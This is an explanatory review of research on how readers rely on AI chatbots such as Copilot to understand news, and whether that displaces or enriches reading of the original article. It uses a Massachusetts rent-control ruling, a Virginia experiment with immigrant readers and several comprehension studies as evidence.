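# Reliance on AI chatbots in forming takeaways from news, and its effect on attention to the original article

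## What over-reliance means when people read news with a chatbot

Over-reliance on a chatbot means relying on its answer more than the answer's quality warrants. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions in conversation, and most can search the web. Some people now use them to make sense of the news. They ask for the background to a confusing story or for advice on what a new law will mean for them, sometimes with the article open and sometimes without having seen it. Researchers in journalism and human-computer interaction have begun to test how this affects understanding. A chatbot might help a reader get more out of an article, but it might also give her an answer good enough that she skims the article or never opens it. Her understanding of the news would then depend on how accurate the answer was.

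### One story in three settings

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Judicial Court, the highest court in Massachusetts, ruled that a proposal for statewide rent control could not go on the November ballot. The measure would have limited rent increases to inflation or 5 percent, whichever was lower, in all 351 of the state's cities and towns, CommonWealth Beacon (2026) reported. The court rejected it because of one brief line exempting non-profits and religious institutions. The Massachusetts constitution does not allow ballot petitions on religious matters, and Justice Frank Gaziano wrote that the exemption made the petition subject to that ban, according to CBS News' *Rent control question cannot appear on ballot in November*. Tenant advocates called the exemption a minor and easily fixable error, while a spokesman for the campaign against the measure said the ruling "puts the issue to rest", according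 to Axios' *Massachusetts high court rejects rent control ballot question* (2026).

Suppose a tenant in Springfield hears about the ruling and wants to know whether a cap on her rent is still possible.

She might have a news article open with a chatbot beside it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement, a Copilot sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that can summarise the page in the current tab or look for information elsewhere. She reaches the sentence about religion, cannot see what religion has to do with rent, and asks the chatbot. The article stays on her screen, so she can quickly check the reply against it.

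Or she might use the chatbot in place of the article. She types her question into an app on her phone and gets a few paragraphs with links underneath. She sees no reporting unless she follows a link.

The remaining setting is an AI search summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, a generated answer that a search engine shows above its links. She ran a search and the summary came with it, without her asking for a chatbot. Google switches the feature off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows it for more contextual ones, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). So she would probably have seen ordinary news links on the day of the ruling, but a search for the background some weeks later might well have produced a summary.

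Findings from one setting do not easily apply to another. When a reader already has the article open, it is unclear how closely she reads it and whether she remembers the article's account or the chatbot's. When she uses a chatbot on her phone, she may not open an article at all. A search summary can draw her attention away from a page of links, but she might have ignored those links anyway.

### How a chatbot answers a question about the news

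A language model, the program that generates a chatbot's text, learns from material collected before a certain date, so it has no record of later events. To answer questions about those events, the chatbot searches the web, feeds text from some of the pages into the model, generates an answer from that text and attaches links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Detail can be lost at every step, starting with the question.

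If the tenant asks why the court banned rent control, her question contains a false premise. The state had banned rent control three decades earlier, and the court only stopped voters from deciding whether to repeal the ban, according to GBH (2026), a Boston public broadcaster. A good answer would correct her first. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots about same-day BBC reporting and found that accuracy fell sharply when the questions contained subtle false premises.

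A chatbot's search can bring back the wrong page or an old one. On 3 November 2026, Massachusetts voted on another housing measure, Question 7, which would have reduced the minimum lot size for single-family homes. A Harvard Crimson report dated 5 November, *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026), listed it among the measures that voters had supported. A day later the Associated Press projected that it had narrowly failed, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts voters narrowly reject Ballot Question 7 on single-family home zoning* (2026). A chatbot that retrieved only the earlier page would give the wrong result, with a working link to a real newspaper. Someone who read only that article would make the same mistake, but would see the date.

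In the BBC test, Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of errors to the chatbot finding the wrong source or failing to find relevant content. They also found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and so picked up different details from those in the local reporting. When a chatbot had the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. But the test asked for single facts, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks, and offered five options. Explaining a court's reasons is harder than finding the name of a city, so this accuracy is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what a ruling means.

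The model may lose that explanation in the next step, when it composes its answer. Schofield and Ferland (2026), in *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure*, open their story for the Daily Hampshire Gazette with tenants' anger at a ruling that the petition was unconstitutional because of clauses referring to religion. The shorter version "the court ruled the rent control petition unconstitutional" is still true, but the tenant could easily conclude from it that the constitution forbids rent control and that signing a redrafted petition would be pointless. A lost attribution can mislead her in the other direction. The measure's supporters consider the exemption "easily fixable", and if the answer doesn't attribute that phrase to them, it reads as a fact about the law.

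The links at the end of a chatbot's answer do not always support the text above them. When one participant in the study by Seymour and colleagues asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, the citations included a site offering training in how to talk to people in distress, which has "sage and thyme" in its web address. The researchers interviewed 20 people recruited at their university as they looked up a cooking ingredient and planned a day out, so the study does not give a rate of bad citations, and none of the tasks involved news. But participants took the presence of links as a sign that an answer was accurate and mostly felt no need to open them, a habit that would matter for news.

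### What counts as relying too much

A *takeaway* is what a reader concludes from a story and would tell someone else about what happened, why, and what to do about it. The Springfield tenant's takeaway might be that the court blocked the rent control question over a religious exemption, and that she should look out for a new petition. *Reliance* means basing a takeaway on a chatbot's answer, whether or not that is wise. Relying on the answer does her no harm if it is correct and complete enough for her purpose.

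*Over-reliance* means relying on a chatbot's answer more than its quality warrants, for example by accepting an error that the article would have corrected. To show it, a researcher has to know both how good the answer was and how far the reader believed it. Surveys of trust measure only the reader's belief. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 72% of people who used AI for news in nine countries trusted the answers, but most of that trust was reasonable if the answers were mostly sound.

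Two ideas from psychology help explain how reliance becomes over-reliance. Automation bias is the habit of treating a machine's output as what Seymour and colleagues, quoting earlier research, call a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a reader sees a confident answer and stops checking. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It is often sensible, but someone who hands over the work of interpreting an article may not practise that skill or remember what the article said.

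*Displacement* occurs when a reader gives the original article less attention than she would have without the chatbot. *Enrichment* occurs when she understands the story better with the chatbot than with the article alone. Both can happen to the same reader. The tenant might skip the second half of a long article because the chatbot has explained the religious exemption clearly, and come away better informed than if she had struggled to the end. Or she might read every word, ask one question, and believe a wrong reply over what she had read. In that case she has over-relied on the chatbot without any displacement.

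### What the reader would have done otherwise

Whether a chatbot displaces attention to an article depends on what the reader would have done without it. A tenant who asks a chatbot about the ruling may pay much less attention to an article she would otherwise have read in full, but she loses no attention to one she would never have opened.

If 100 people ask a chatbot about the ruling and none of them opens an article afterwards, the number of readings the chatbot has displaced depends on how many of them would otherwise have read one. Whether that number is 10 or 70, click-through (following a link to the original article) is zero, so a low click-through figure cannot establish displacement by itself.

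The same person can't read a story for the first time both with and without a chatbot, so a study of whether chatbots displace article reading needs a comparison group without one, preferably assigned at random. People who choose to use chatbots for news already differ from other readers. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. A survey comparing users with non-users might therefore find that users read more articles, even if chatbots had reduced how much each of them read. The figures also give publishers some reason to worry, because the people most likely to use chatbots for news have the most reading to displace.

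The instructions participants receive also matter. In *The News Says, the Bot Says*, Zhang, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) gave 144 people in Virginia an hour to read a set of housing articles with Copilot's help, then asked them to retell the news and traced each takeaway to the article or to the chatbot. This measures reliance unusually directly. The design can show how groups of readers differ in their use of Copilot, but not how much attention it drew away from the articles, because every participant had Copilot and was told to read.

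To show enrichment, we also have to compare chatbot users with people who read the article alone. Someone who would otherwise have read nothing may learn a good deal from a chatbot's three paragraphs, but that gain does not show whether the chatbot improved on the article.

### The article and the document behind it

People who worry about chatbots and news often want readers to go back to the primary source, which can mean two things. In discussions of publishing, it usually means the news report. The Reuters Institute uses "original sources" to mean news articles when it writes about readers clicking through. A lawyer or a historian would say that the primary source for the rent control story is the court's 27-page ruling. Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *Massachusetts High Court Takes Rent-Control Initiative Off 2026 Ballot* (2026) identifies that ruling as *Cella v. Attorney General*.

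The *original article* is the news report that a chatbot's answer draws on or that the reader has open. The *underlying document* is the record, study, speech or official page on which the article is based. A chatbot that linked the tenant straight to the ruling would take her closer to the evidence but away from the original article. The publisher would count that as a lost visit. The tenant would miss the reactions to the ruling, which the court's opinion cannot include, and the dispute over whether the exemption is easy to fix, which appears only in the reporting.

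Articles also leave out details. CBS News opened its story by describing an exemption for religious facilities, while GBH quoted the attorney general's summary of the petition, in which the exemption also covered educational and non-profit housing. A chatbot's answer could match one of these articles and still omit part of the petition. Checking the answer against the original article shows whether the chatbot passed on the reporting accurately, but not necessarily whether the reader has an accurate picture of the case.

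### How many people use chatbots for news

Deliberate use of chatbots for news is still uncommon. In the 2026 Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, 10% of people across 48 markets said they used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% named AI as their main source of news. Use was more common in the youngest group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). The report found no increase over the year in several markets, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany.

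Far more people see AI answers without going to a chatbot. A separate survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, covered the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Australia, Argentina, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Its co-author Simon reports that 57% of respondents across these nine countries had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in search engines during the previous week. The figure was 54% across six countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. These percentages cover searches of every kind, so the share of people who saw an AI summary while looking for news must be smaller. The survey question did not measure that share separately.

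The two 2026 reports cover different sets of countries, and their figures do not fully match. Simon puts the use of AI for news at 9% across the six countries that the generative AI survey has followed since 2024, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. The Digital News Report found no rise in the United States, which is one of the six. Both results can be right, since the average across six countries can rise while the figure for one of them stays flat.

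## Immigrants and locals in Virginia reading housing news with Copilot

The Virginia experiment by Zhang and colleagues ran for about three months from October 2023. A third of its 144 readers had grown up in the state, and the rest had moved there from China or Vietnam. The researchers wanted to know whether the groups would ask Copilot different things and draw on its answers to different degrees when retelling the news. The immigrants drew on its answers more, most clearly for advice. It is much less clear whether this made them pay less attention to the articles.

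### Four articles and an optional chatbot

Each group had 48 members. The immigrants were about 27 years old on average and had lived in the United States for five or six years, while the locals averaged 35. Everyone had a degree and a job. All the immigrants rated their English at "limited working proficiency", which roughly means they could manage everyday conversation but lacked a confident command of grammar.

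Zhang (2026), the experiment's first author, reprints the four articles in a doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Reader-Oriented News Experience for Immigrants Through Chatbot Design*. One reported that rents had peaked because builders had finished so many new apartments. Another covered President Biden's "Renters Bill of Rights" and the lawmakers who wanted him to go further. The third was a local story about three new Virginia laws on rent notices, mass non-renewals and refunds for uninhabitable apartments. The fourth reported on why house prices in the state stayed high while sales slowed. The articles ran from 500 to 762 words, and none was an opinion piece.

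Participants worked on their own computers and shared their screens with a researcher over Zoom. The article was on the left of the screen, and Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, was on the right. After a tutorial and a practice article, participants read the four stories in varying order. They could ask Copilot anything, in any language, or ignore it. On average they spent five and a half minutes with each article and five minutes retelling it, and these times did not differ significantly between the groups.

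### What the readers asked

The readers asked 1,845 questions, about three per person per article. Chinese immigrants typed 45% of their questions in Mandarin, and Vietnamese immigrants typed 57% in Vietnamese. Two of the researchers sorted the questions into seven types. A third person sorted them without seeing the first results and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

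The table gives an example of each type, some of them translated, and compares each immigrant group with the locals.

| Type of question | Example | Chinese immigrants | Vietnamese immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word explanation | "What is the meaning of glut?" | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Text summary | "Can you briefly summarize this news?" | up 103% | up 63% |
| Viewpoint synthesis: explaining an issue from what the article reports | "Why is housing growth slow?" | no clear difference | down 36% |
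| Referential fact: a detail behind something the article mentions | Which US cities have rent control? | down 60% | down 50% |
| Broader impact: consequences the article does not discuss | How would Biden's plan affect unsubsidised housing? | down 75% | down 80% |
| Practical guidance | "Can you give me advice on finding an affordable apartment?" | up 93% | up 145% |
| Conversational repair | "I asked about mortgage interest rates, not deposit interest rates." | up 126% | up 76% |

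These percentages come from a regression on counts, so the 93% means that Chinese immigrants asked for practical guidance nearly twice as often as locals of the same age and gender, with the same interest in housing, the same experience with chatbots and the same total number of questions. The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 224% for that increase, and from 49% to 88% for the 75% drop in questions about broader impact.

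Zhang and colleagues group viewpoint synthesis, referential facts and broader impact as "analytical thinking", and conclude that both immigrant groups did less of it. This fits the Vietnamese immigrants' questions. But the Chinese immigrants appear to have asked at least as many viewpoint questions as the locals, so their shortfall was in questions about facts and consequences outside the article.

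I would be wary of reading even that as a lack of interest in analysis.

Because the comparison holds the total number of questions constant, more requests for summaries mean fewer questions of other kinds. A reader who uses two of her three questions to understand the English has only one left to ask about the policy's consequences. A chat log also doesn't show what she worked out on her own.

Immigrants had to use repair questions to correct Copilot more often than locals did, so they got less out of the same number of questions. One Vietnamese reader, for example, had to explain that the question was about the United States and not Mỹ Đình, a place in Vietnam whose name begins with a Vietnamese word for America.

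### Tracing a takeaway to its source

After each article, participants retold the story in writing for someone with a background like their own. They could no longer see the article or the chat. They wrote 576 retellings in total.

To break down participants' takeaways, the researchers adapted a 1993 theory by the communication scholar Robert Entman about how journalists frame events. They looked for descriptions of what was happening, causes, and suggested actions. One participant's retelling of the article on rents included all three. The participant said that rents had been falling for months (description) because builders had put up so many apartments (cause), and that now was a good time to lock in a lease (action).

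The researchers then compared each segment with the article and with the answers Copilot had given that reader. They assigned a segment to the article if it overlapped only with the article, to the chatbot if it overlapped with Copilot's answers, and to the reader's "external insight" if it appeared in neither. In the example, the cause appears in the article, which names new housing as the big reason for the slowdown. The advice about the lease does not, so it must have come from Copilot or the reader.

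There were 576 retellings, but the analysis has at most 144 data points. Zhang and colleagues counted each person once because they found that a reader's four retellings always contained the same elements and drew on the same sources. This consistency is surprising because the article on house prices is largely about causes and the one on the new laws barely covers them, so one would expect a reader's retellings of the two to differ.

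### Where causes and advice came from

The results are odds ratios comparing immigrants with locals. A ratio above 1 means the immigrants had higher odds of using that source, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

| Element and source | Chinese immigrants (95% interval) | Vietnamese immigrants (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, from the chatbot | 4.46 (0.67 to 29.65) | 3.93 (0.76 to 20.32) |
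| Causes, from the chatbot | 23.60 (3.67 to 151.80) | 2.72 (0.81 to 9.08) |
| Causes, from the article | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.31) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.34) |
| Suggested actions, from the chatbot | 9.34 (2.19 to 39.87) | 50.69 (4.31 to 596.85) |
| Suggested actions, from the article | 0.10 (0.01 to 1.56) | 0.94 (0.07 to 13.33) |

Chinese and Vietnamese immigrants both drew on the chatbot more than locals did when suggesting actions, and drew on the article less when naming causes. Only the Chinese immigrants clearly drew on the chatbot more than locals for causes. Their odds of suggesting any action were also about 3.6 times those of locals, while the Vietnamese immigrants did not differ from locals on this measure.

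The intervals are extremely wide, partly because the comparisons include few people. Only 69 of the 96 Chinese immigrants and locals suggested any action, and only 51 of the 96 Vietnamese immigrants and locals. The interval around the ratio of 50.69 runs from 4 to almost 600, so there is good evidence of a difference but almost none about how large it is.

### What an odds ratio of 23.6 means

The figure of 23.6 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that 10% of locals took causes from the chatbot. Their odds would be 0.10 divided by 0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 23.6 gives odds of 2.62 for the Chinese immigrants, which is a share of about 72% (2.62 divided by 3.62). The Chinese immigrants would then be about seven times as likely as locals to take causes from the chatbot, not 23.6 times. The ends of the interval,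 3.67 and 151.8, would give shares of 29% and 94%.

Zhang and colleagues report the same result as a 2,260% increase in the odds, which is 23.6 minus 1 written as a percentage. A share that starts at 10% could not grow that much without exceeding 100%.

The 10% is invented to make the arithmetic easy. The real figure for locals was probably far higher, based on a rough calculation from the paper's fit statistics. One of these, Nagelkerke's R², measures how far a model improves on guessing from the overall average, and it depends partly on how evenly people split between the two outcomes. For causes taken from the chatbot, an R² of 0.51, a chi-square of 36.52 and a sample of 91 imply a split of about 71 to 20. The 71 must be the readers who used the chatbot, because the opposite split is inconsistent with the results for the Vietnamese immigrants. At most 48 of those 71 were Chinese immigrants,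 so at least 23 were locals, more than half of the locals who gave a cause.

If 60% of locals passed on causes that they could have got from Copilot, the same odds ratio of 23.6 implies that about 97% of Chinese immigrants did, with an interval from 85% to 99.6%. These conversions are approximate because the published ratio also adjusts for age and the other background measures. The difference is still substantial, but unlike in the case of 72% against 10%, most people in both groups would have passed on such causes, including people who had spoken English all their lives and lived in Virginia for most of that time.

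### Whether the chatbot displaced the article

Because every reader had Copilot, we can't conclude that the chatbot drew immigrants away from the articles. Without it, they might have taken even less from the stories, particularly if their English was limited.

The way the researchers assigned sources also makes reliance on the chatbot look greater than it may have been. Two people might both read in the article on rents that new apartments have brought rents down, and both say so in their retelling. If one of them also asked Copilot for a summary, and it repeated the point, her explanation appears to count as the chatbot's even if she read the whole article, since "article" meant content found only in the article. The other reader's explanation would count as the article's. The results for descriptions fit this interpretation, because the ratios for article and chatbot are exact mirror images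 of each other, as they would be if each reader had to count as one or the other.

This affects the groups unequally, because Chinese immigrants asked for about twice as many summaries as locals, and Vietnamese immigrants asked for 63% more than locals. Each summary put more of the article's content into the chat and so moved it out of the "article" category. Some of the gap in causes could therefore arise even if all three groups had read with equal care, though it is hard to say how much. Adjusting for the number of summaries each reader requested would help, but the published models adjust only for the total number of questions.

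The instructions for the retelling also encouraged participants to pass on Copilot's tips. As reprinted by Zhang, they asked participants to imagine a friend who had just moved to the area, include whatever would help that friend, and share anything valuable the chatbot had told them. The retellings therefore show what people chose to tell a newcomer when invited to use the chatbot's material, which is a little different from what they had concluded themselves.

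Suggested actions are weak evidence of displacement for another reason. Most of the articles offered a renter little to act on. The report on rents has no advice about leases, and the one on Biden's plan is mostly about what federal agencies might do. The researchers defined practical guidance as advice that goes beyond what the article explicitly discusses, so a reader who got such advice from Copilot was adding to the article. The article on Virginia's new laws is an exception. It explains that tenants have seven days to give notice that an apartment is uninhabitable, and quotes a lawyer's suggestion to file a "tenant's assertion" at the courthouse instead of withholding rent. It would be a real loss if readers had repeated Copilot's general tips and left out these details. The published results are not broken down by article, so we can't tell whether this happened.

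Among the Vietnamese immigrants, Copilot's suggestions seem to have replaced the readers' own. Their odds of suggesting an action found in neither the article nor the chat were 94% lower than those of locals. They used the article for advice about as much as locals did, though the interval for that estimate was very wide. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Vietnamese communities in the United States are less cohesive than Chinese ones, which might make people more reluctant to share personal views with others of the same background, but the experiment didn't test this.

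The summaries are the best hint that Copilot replaced some reading, because a summary can stand in for the article, unlike a definition of "glut". The immigrants also spent about as long with each article as the locals did, despite reading in a second language and asking a similar number of questions, so some of them may have skipped parts of the text. But a summary in Mandarin might equally have helped a reader get through the English faster. It would matter whether she asked for the summary before reading or afterwards, to check that she had understood.

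### How accurate Copilot's answers were

Zhang later used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to check each answer in the chat logs against the article and general knowledge. It classified 81.7% of the answers given to locals as free of made-up or false claims, compared with 74.0% for Chinese immigrants and 70.1% for Vietnamese immigrants. The groups that relied more on Copilot seem to have received less accurate answers.

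These figures are uncertain. Zhang reviewed 150 answers per group by hand and agreed with the model on 85% of those given to locals, 81% of those given to Chinese immigrants and 77% of those given to Vietnamese immigrants. That much disagreement matters because the gaps between the groups are only 8 to 12 percentage points. Some of the model's mistakes counted unfairly against Copilot. The model marked down a recommendation of Zeus Living, a temporary housing provider, because the company closed in 2023, although it was still operating when the participant asked. The model also tended to treat reasonable inferences about a policy as fabrications. Other mistakes were in Copilot's favor. For example, when a participant asked in Chinese what "vacancy rates" meant, Copilot answered about vacancy rates in China, and the model accepted this because the facts were right.

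Even a perfect check for false claims in Copilot's answers would not show how many of them readers believed and passed on, because nobody traced those claims into the retellings. The experiment therefore measures reliance but not over-reliance.

The readers' own ratings do not fill this gap. Both immigrant groups rated the value of their reading at about 5.3 out of 7, against 4.9 for locals. Zhang and colleagues worry that immigrants might not notice when they had been misled, which is possible. But the ratings may also differ because the questions asked, among other things, whether the reading had taught them about local services, and people who grew up in Virginia had less to learn.

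### Enrichment or a shift of attention

Zhang and colleagues present their findings as a dilemma. A chatbot can lead readers to information they would otherwise have overlooked. But readers may also come to depend on its answers and pay less attention to the article, in which case the chatbot would "merely shift their attention from one set of information to another". The researchers do not think designers should favour either the chatbot or the article, and recommend tools that encourage readers to consult several sources, especially before acting on the news.

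The questions show both possibilities. One Vietnamese immigrant, reading about a proposed rent control measure, asked whether the government had programmes to help with rent. The article did not cover existing programmes, so a correct answer would have added to what that reader knew. A summary adds nothing for a reader who has understood the article, and if she asks for one instead of reading, it can only shift her attention away from the article. The same person might make both kinds of request within five minutes. Whether Copilot adds to a reader's knowledge or draws attention from the article may therefore depend less on who is reading than on what she asks for. The researchers had the data to investigate this, since they knew what each person had asked and where their takeaways came from.

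In a follow-up, Zhang and Gao (2026) brought together 11 immigrant readers and 7 journalists from the Washington area to design news tools. Zhang's dissertation draws from this work an "unaddressed-or-unaccountable" paradox, in which mainstream news often fails to address immigrants' circumstances, while the informal channels that do address them are not accountable to an editor. A chatbot beside a professionally reported article might offer some of the benefits of both, but it might also be another unaccountable source.

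### Local knowledge or language

Zhang and colleagues explain immigrants' greater reliance on Copilot by citing earlier research showing that people who know little about a subject rely heavily on AI, particularly when they think highly of its abilities. Immigrants know less about how American housing works, so they have less to judge an answer by and may not know which further questions to ask. The researchers compare this to the "cold start" problem in computing, where a new system has too little information to make good recommendations.

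The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure local knowledge. It recorded how long each immigrant had lived in the United States, which varied considerably. If lack of local knowledge was the cause, recent arrivals should have relied on Copilot more than immigrants who had lived in the country for a decade. The published models do not include length of residence, so this prediction remains untested.

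Language could produce much the same pattern. Chinese immigrants wrote 86% of their retellings in Mandarin, and Vietnamese immigrants wrote 96% of theirs in Vietnamese. Copilot could give them an explanation in the language they were about to write in, whereas they would have had to translate the article's English explanation from memory. Studying people who had just moved to Virginia from another state, such as Ohio, could help separate the two causes, because they would know English but lack the local knowledge.

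The language of a question can also change the answer. Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* describes research in which Copilot was asked in Swedish, from a Swedish internet address, about an election. It relied heavily on English-language sources and cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, which the researchers attribute to the publishers blocking AI companies from collecting their pages. In Virginia, readers who asked in Vietnamese may likewise have received material from different sources than those who asked in English. The immigrants and locals also differed in age by eight years. The Virginia researchers could adjust statistically for age but not for language, because every local was a native English speaker and none of the immigrants was fluent.

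Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied two nationalities in one state and a single topic, chosen because it mattered to everyone. All the participants had degrees, and the measure of English did not separate reading from writing. Copilot has also changed a great deal since 2023, so it may now misunderstand Vietnamese questions less often. The shared screen is probably the most important limit on what the study shows about attention to the article. The researchers tried not to watch constantly, but participants had agreed to spend an hour reading and knew that someone could see their screens. A person reading unwatched at home, who has just received a clear summary in her own language, has much less reason to go on to the article.

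## Comprehension tests when AI help accompanies the text

The Virginia experiment did not include a test with right and wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether Copilot improved understanding. A few other experiments did test understanding. In two of them, people who read the news with an AI-written explanation or summary scored higher than people who read the article alone. In a school experiment, students learned less by questioning a chatbot about a text than by taking notes on it, but the researchers did not test anyone who only read it.

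### A news quiz with a written supplement

Ouyang (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented LLM Agents Aid Journalism in Interpreting and Framing News*, randomly assigned 60 people recruited online to three groups of 20. All of them read the news and then took a multiple-choice quiz. Those who read only the original article got 64.5% of the answers right. Those who also read a supplement that GPT-4 had written directly from the article got 69.2%, and those who instead read a supplement designed to clear up likely confusions alongside the article got 85.7%.

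To find those confusions, Ouyang had language models play an audience of specialists in finance, law, agriculture and technology, each with its own background knowledge. The models listed what was unclear in the article and exchanged questions over several rounds, and the system turned this discussion into the supplement. In the paper's example, the article reports that the World Bank will double its financing for farming businesses to $9 billion a year. The discussion showed that "climate-smart farming" was unclear, so the supplement explained that it includes practices such as crop rotation and drip irrigation.

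The quiz result may not carry over to chatbots, because each supplement was a fixed text that did not adapt to what readers already knew. A chatbot can answer a reader's own questions, but the reader must first notice that something is missing and put it into words. In Virginia, immigrants asked Copilot far fewer questions than locals about consequences that the articles did not discuss. A supplement could have explained some of those consequences without anyone having to ask.

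It is also hard to tell how much of the 21-point gain reflects a better understanding of the news. Ouyang says only that the quiz tested "factual recall and understanding of key concepts", and doesn't give sample questions or say who wrote them and whether the writers had seen the supplements. If a question asked what climate-smart farming involves, one group had just read the answer in the supplement. A correct answer would then show that people can learn from a supplement, but not that it helped them understand the article. Separate scores for the questions the article itself answered would have settled this.

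The scores within each group are also surprisingly similar. In the article-only group, the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, was 5.2 percentage points. On a ten-question quiz, luck alone would give equally able readers a standard deviation of about 15 points. A standard deviation of 5.2 would require about 85 questions, unless nearly everyone got the same ones right. Participants may have taken quizzes on many articles, but Ouyang does not report the number of questions. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the plain supplement's 4.7-point advantage could easily be due to chance, but the targeted supplement would still be clearly ahead of both alternatives.

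Ouyang credits the targeting for this lead, but the two supplements also differed in quality. Three trained raters gave the plain one 3.5 out of 5 for agreeing with the article and 3.8 for covering its main points, and they gave the targeted one 4.8 and 4.65. A more accurate and complete recap would help people on a factual quiz even if it cleared up no confusion.

### AI summaries on financial news

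Cho, Huang, Pacelli and Rennekamp tested a simpler kind of help in a Harvard Business School working paper. They gave business school graduate students randomly chosen news stories, some with an AI summary and some without, and then tested what the students remembered, according to LeCompte in *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*. Ethier (2026), in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest*, reports that the summaries seemed to improve comprehension and recall of the full articles, contrary to the common fear that they encourage skimming. The summaries also directed readers' attention to the points they highlighted.

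A summary might help a reader remember more of the whole article by telling her what to expect. Or she might remember the highlighted points better and the rest less well, which would still raise her score on a test focused mainly on the main points. Her recall of details the summary leaves out would be the most useful measure of whether it displaces reading. Ethier gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

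The working paper also examined 1,734 Wall Street Journal articles, about a third of which carried an AI summary. Those with summaries prompted more trading and stronger market reactions. This suggests that summaries affect what investors do, but trading doesn't show what they understood. The summarised stories may also have mattered more to investors anyway, unless the Journal chose them at random.

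### Taking notes, asking a chatbot, or both

The school experiment tested memory after a longer delay. For *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues recruited 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England between March and July 2024, and analysed the results of 344. Each student studied two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Each passage was about 385 words, the length of a short news story, and students had 10 to 15 minutes to study it. They did not know that a test would follow, so the task was a little more like reading the news than revising for an exam.

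Every student studied one passage with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could define words, explain ideas or summarise the text. For the other passage, 184 students took notes without the chatbot, and 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad. Three days later, the students answered 22 questions on each passage. The table shows their average marks.

| Test and maximum mark | Group 1: chatbot alone | Group 1: notes alone | Group 2: chatbot alone | Group 2: chatbot and notes |
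|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the passage (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension, which required inferences (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall of anything in the passage (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Students did better on tests of facts, comprehension and free recall when they had taken notes than when they had used the chatbot alone. After adjusting for school, passage and other differences, the advantage was 1.9 marks out of 20 on facts (95% interval 1.4 to 2.4) and just under 1 mark out of 12 on comprehension (0.6 to 1.3). Adding a notepad to the chatbot raised scores by only 0.6 marks on facts and 0.35 on comprehension, and made no clear difference to free recall.

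Copying may explain part of this. For about a quarter of the students who had both tools, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers. These students had skipped most of the work of writing notes. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest blocking pasting, or having students question the chatbot first and then take notes without it.

Of the students who compared the chatbot with note-taking, 42% still preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. As a group, they also rated the chatbot more enjoyable and more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Half of the students who tried the chatbot with notes preferred that to the chatbot alone. Only 16% preferred the chatbot alone, most often because it did the work for them. A reader's sense that a chatbot helped is therefore weak evidence that she learned more, and the same caution applies to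 the higher ratings that the immigrants in Virginia gave their reading.

No group in the experiment simply read the passages, which is a large gap for anyone interested in news. The researchers left that group out because they had fewer students than they wanted and expected almost any activity to beat passive reading. But hardly anyone takes notes on the news. If the Springfield tenant doesn't ask a chatbot about the rent control ruling, she will probably read an article once, perhaps while doing something else, and the chatbot might well improve on that. The results show that questioning a chatbot was worse than a good study technique, but not whether it enriched or replaced ordinary reading.

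The results from the school and the news quiz are therefore compatible, since AI help could easily be better than reading alone and worse than taking notes.

### Filling a gap or repeating the text

The kind of help may also matter. An article on the rent control ruling might assume that readers know what a ballot petition is. Rereading the sentence may not help a reader who doesn't know, but a line of background would add to her reading by letting her understand the rest of the story.

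People tend to remember a text better when they have picked out the main point, put it in their own words or connected it to something they already knew. If a chatbot provides the main point, the reader can skip that work. She may find the story clear at the time and still remember it poorly three days later.

But restating a text can help when its wording is the obstacle. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either an original text or an AI-simplified version. The simplified versions raised the share of correct answers by 3.9 percentage points overall and by 14.6 points for biomedical research articles. The overall result held whether or not people could look back at the text while answering. Each person had only one version of a text, so the experiment can't show how people divide their attention when they have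 both. But it suggests that a plain restatement of a court ruling might help the tenant more than a restatement of a news story written for the general public.

The school experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation either. Only 749 of the students' 4,929 messages asked the chatbot to condense the text, so requests for summaries don't easily explain their lower scores. Another 2,265 messages sought more information or a deeper understanding, such as "Why was America afraid of communism?" Most of the students were trying to fill gaps in their knowledge at least some of the time.

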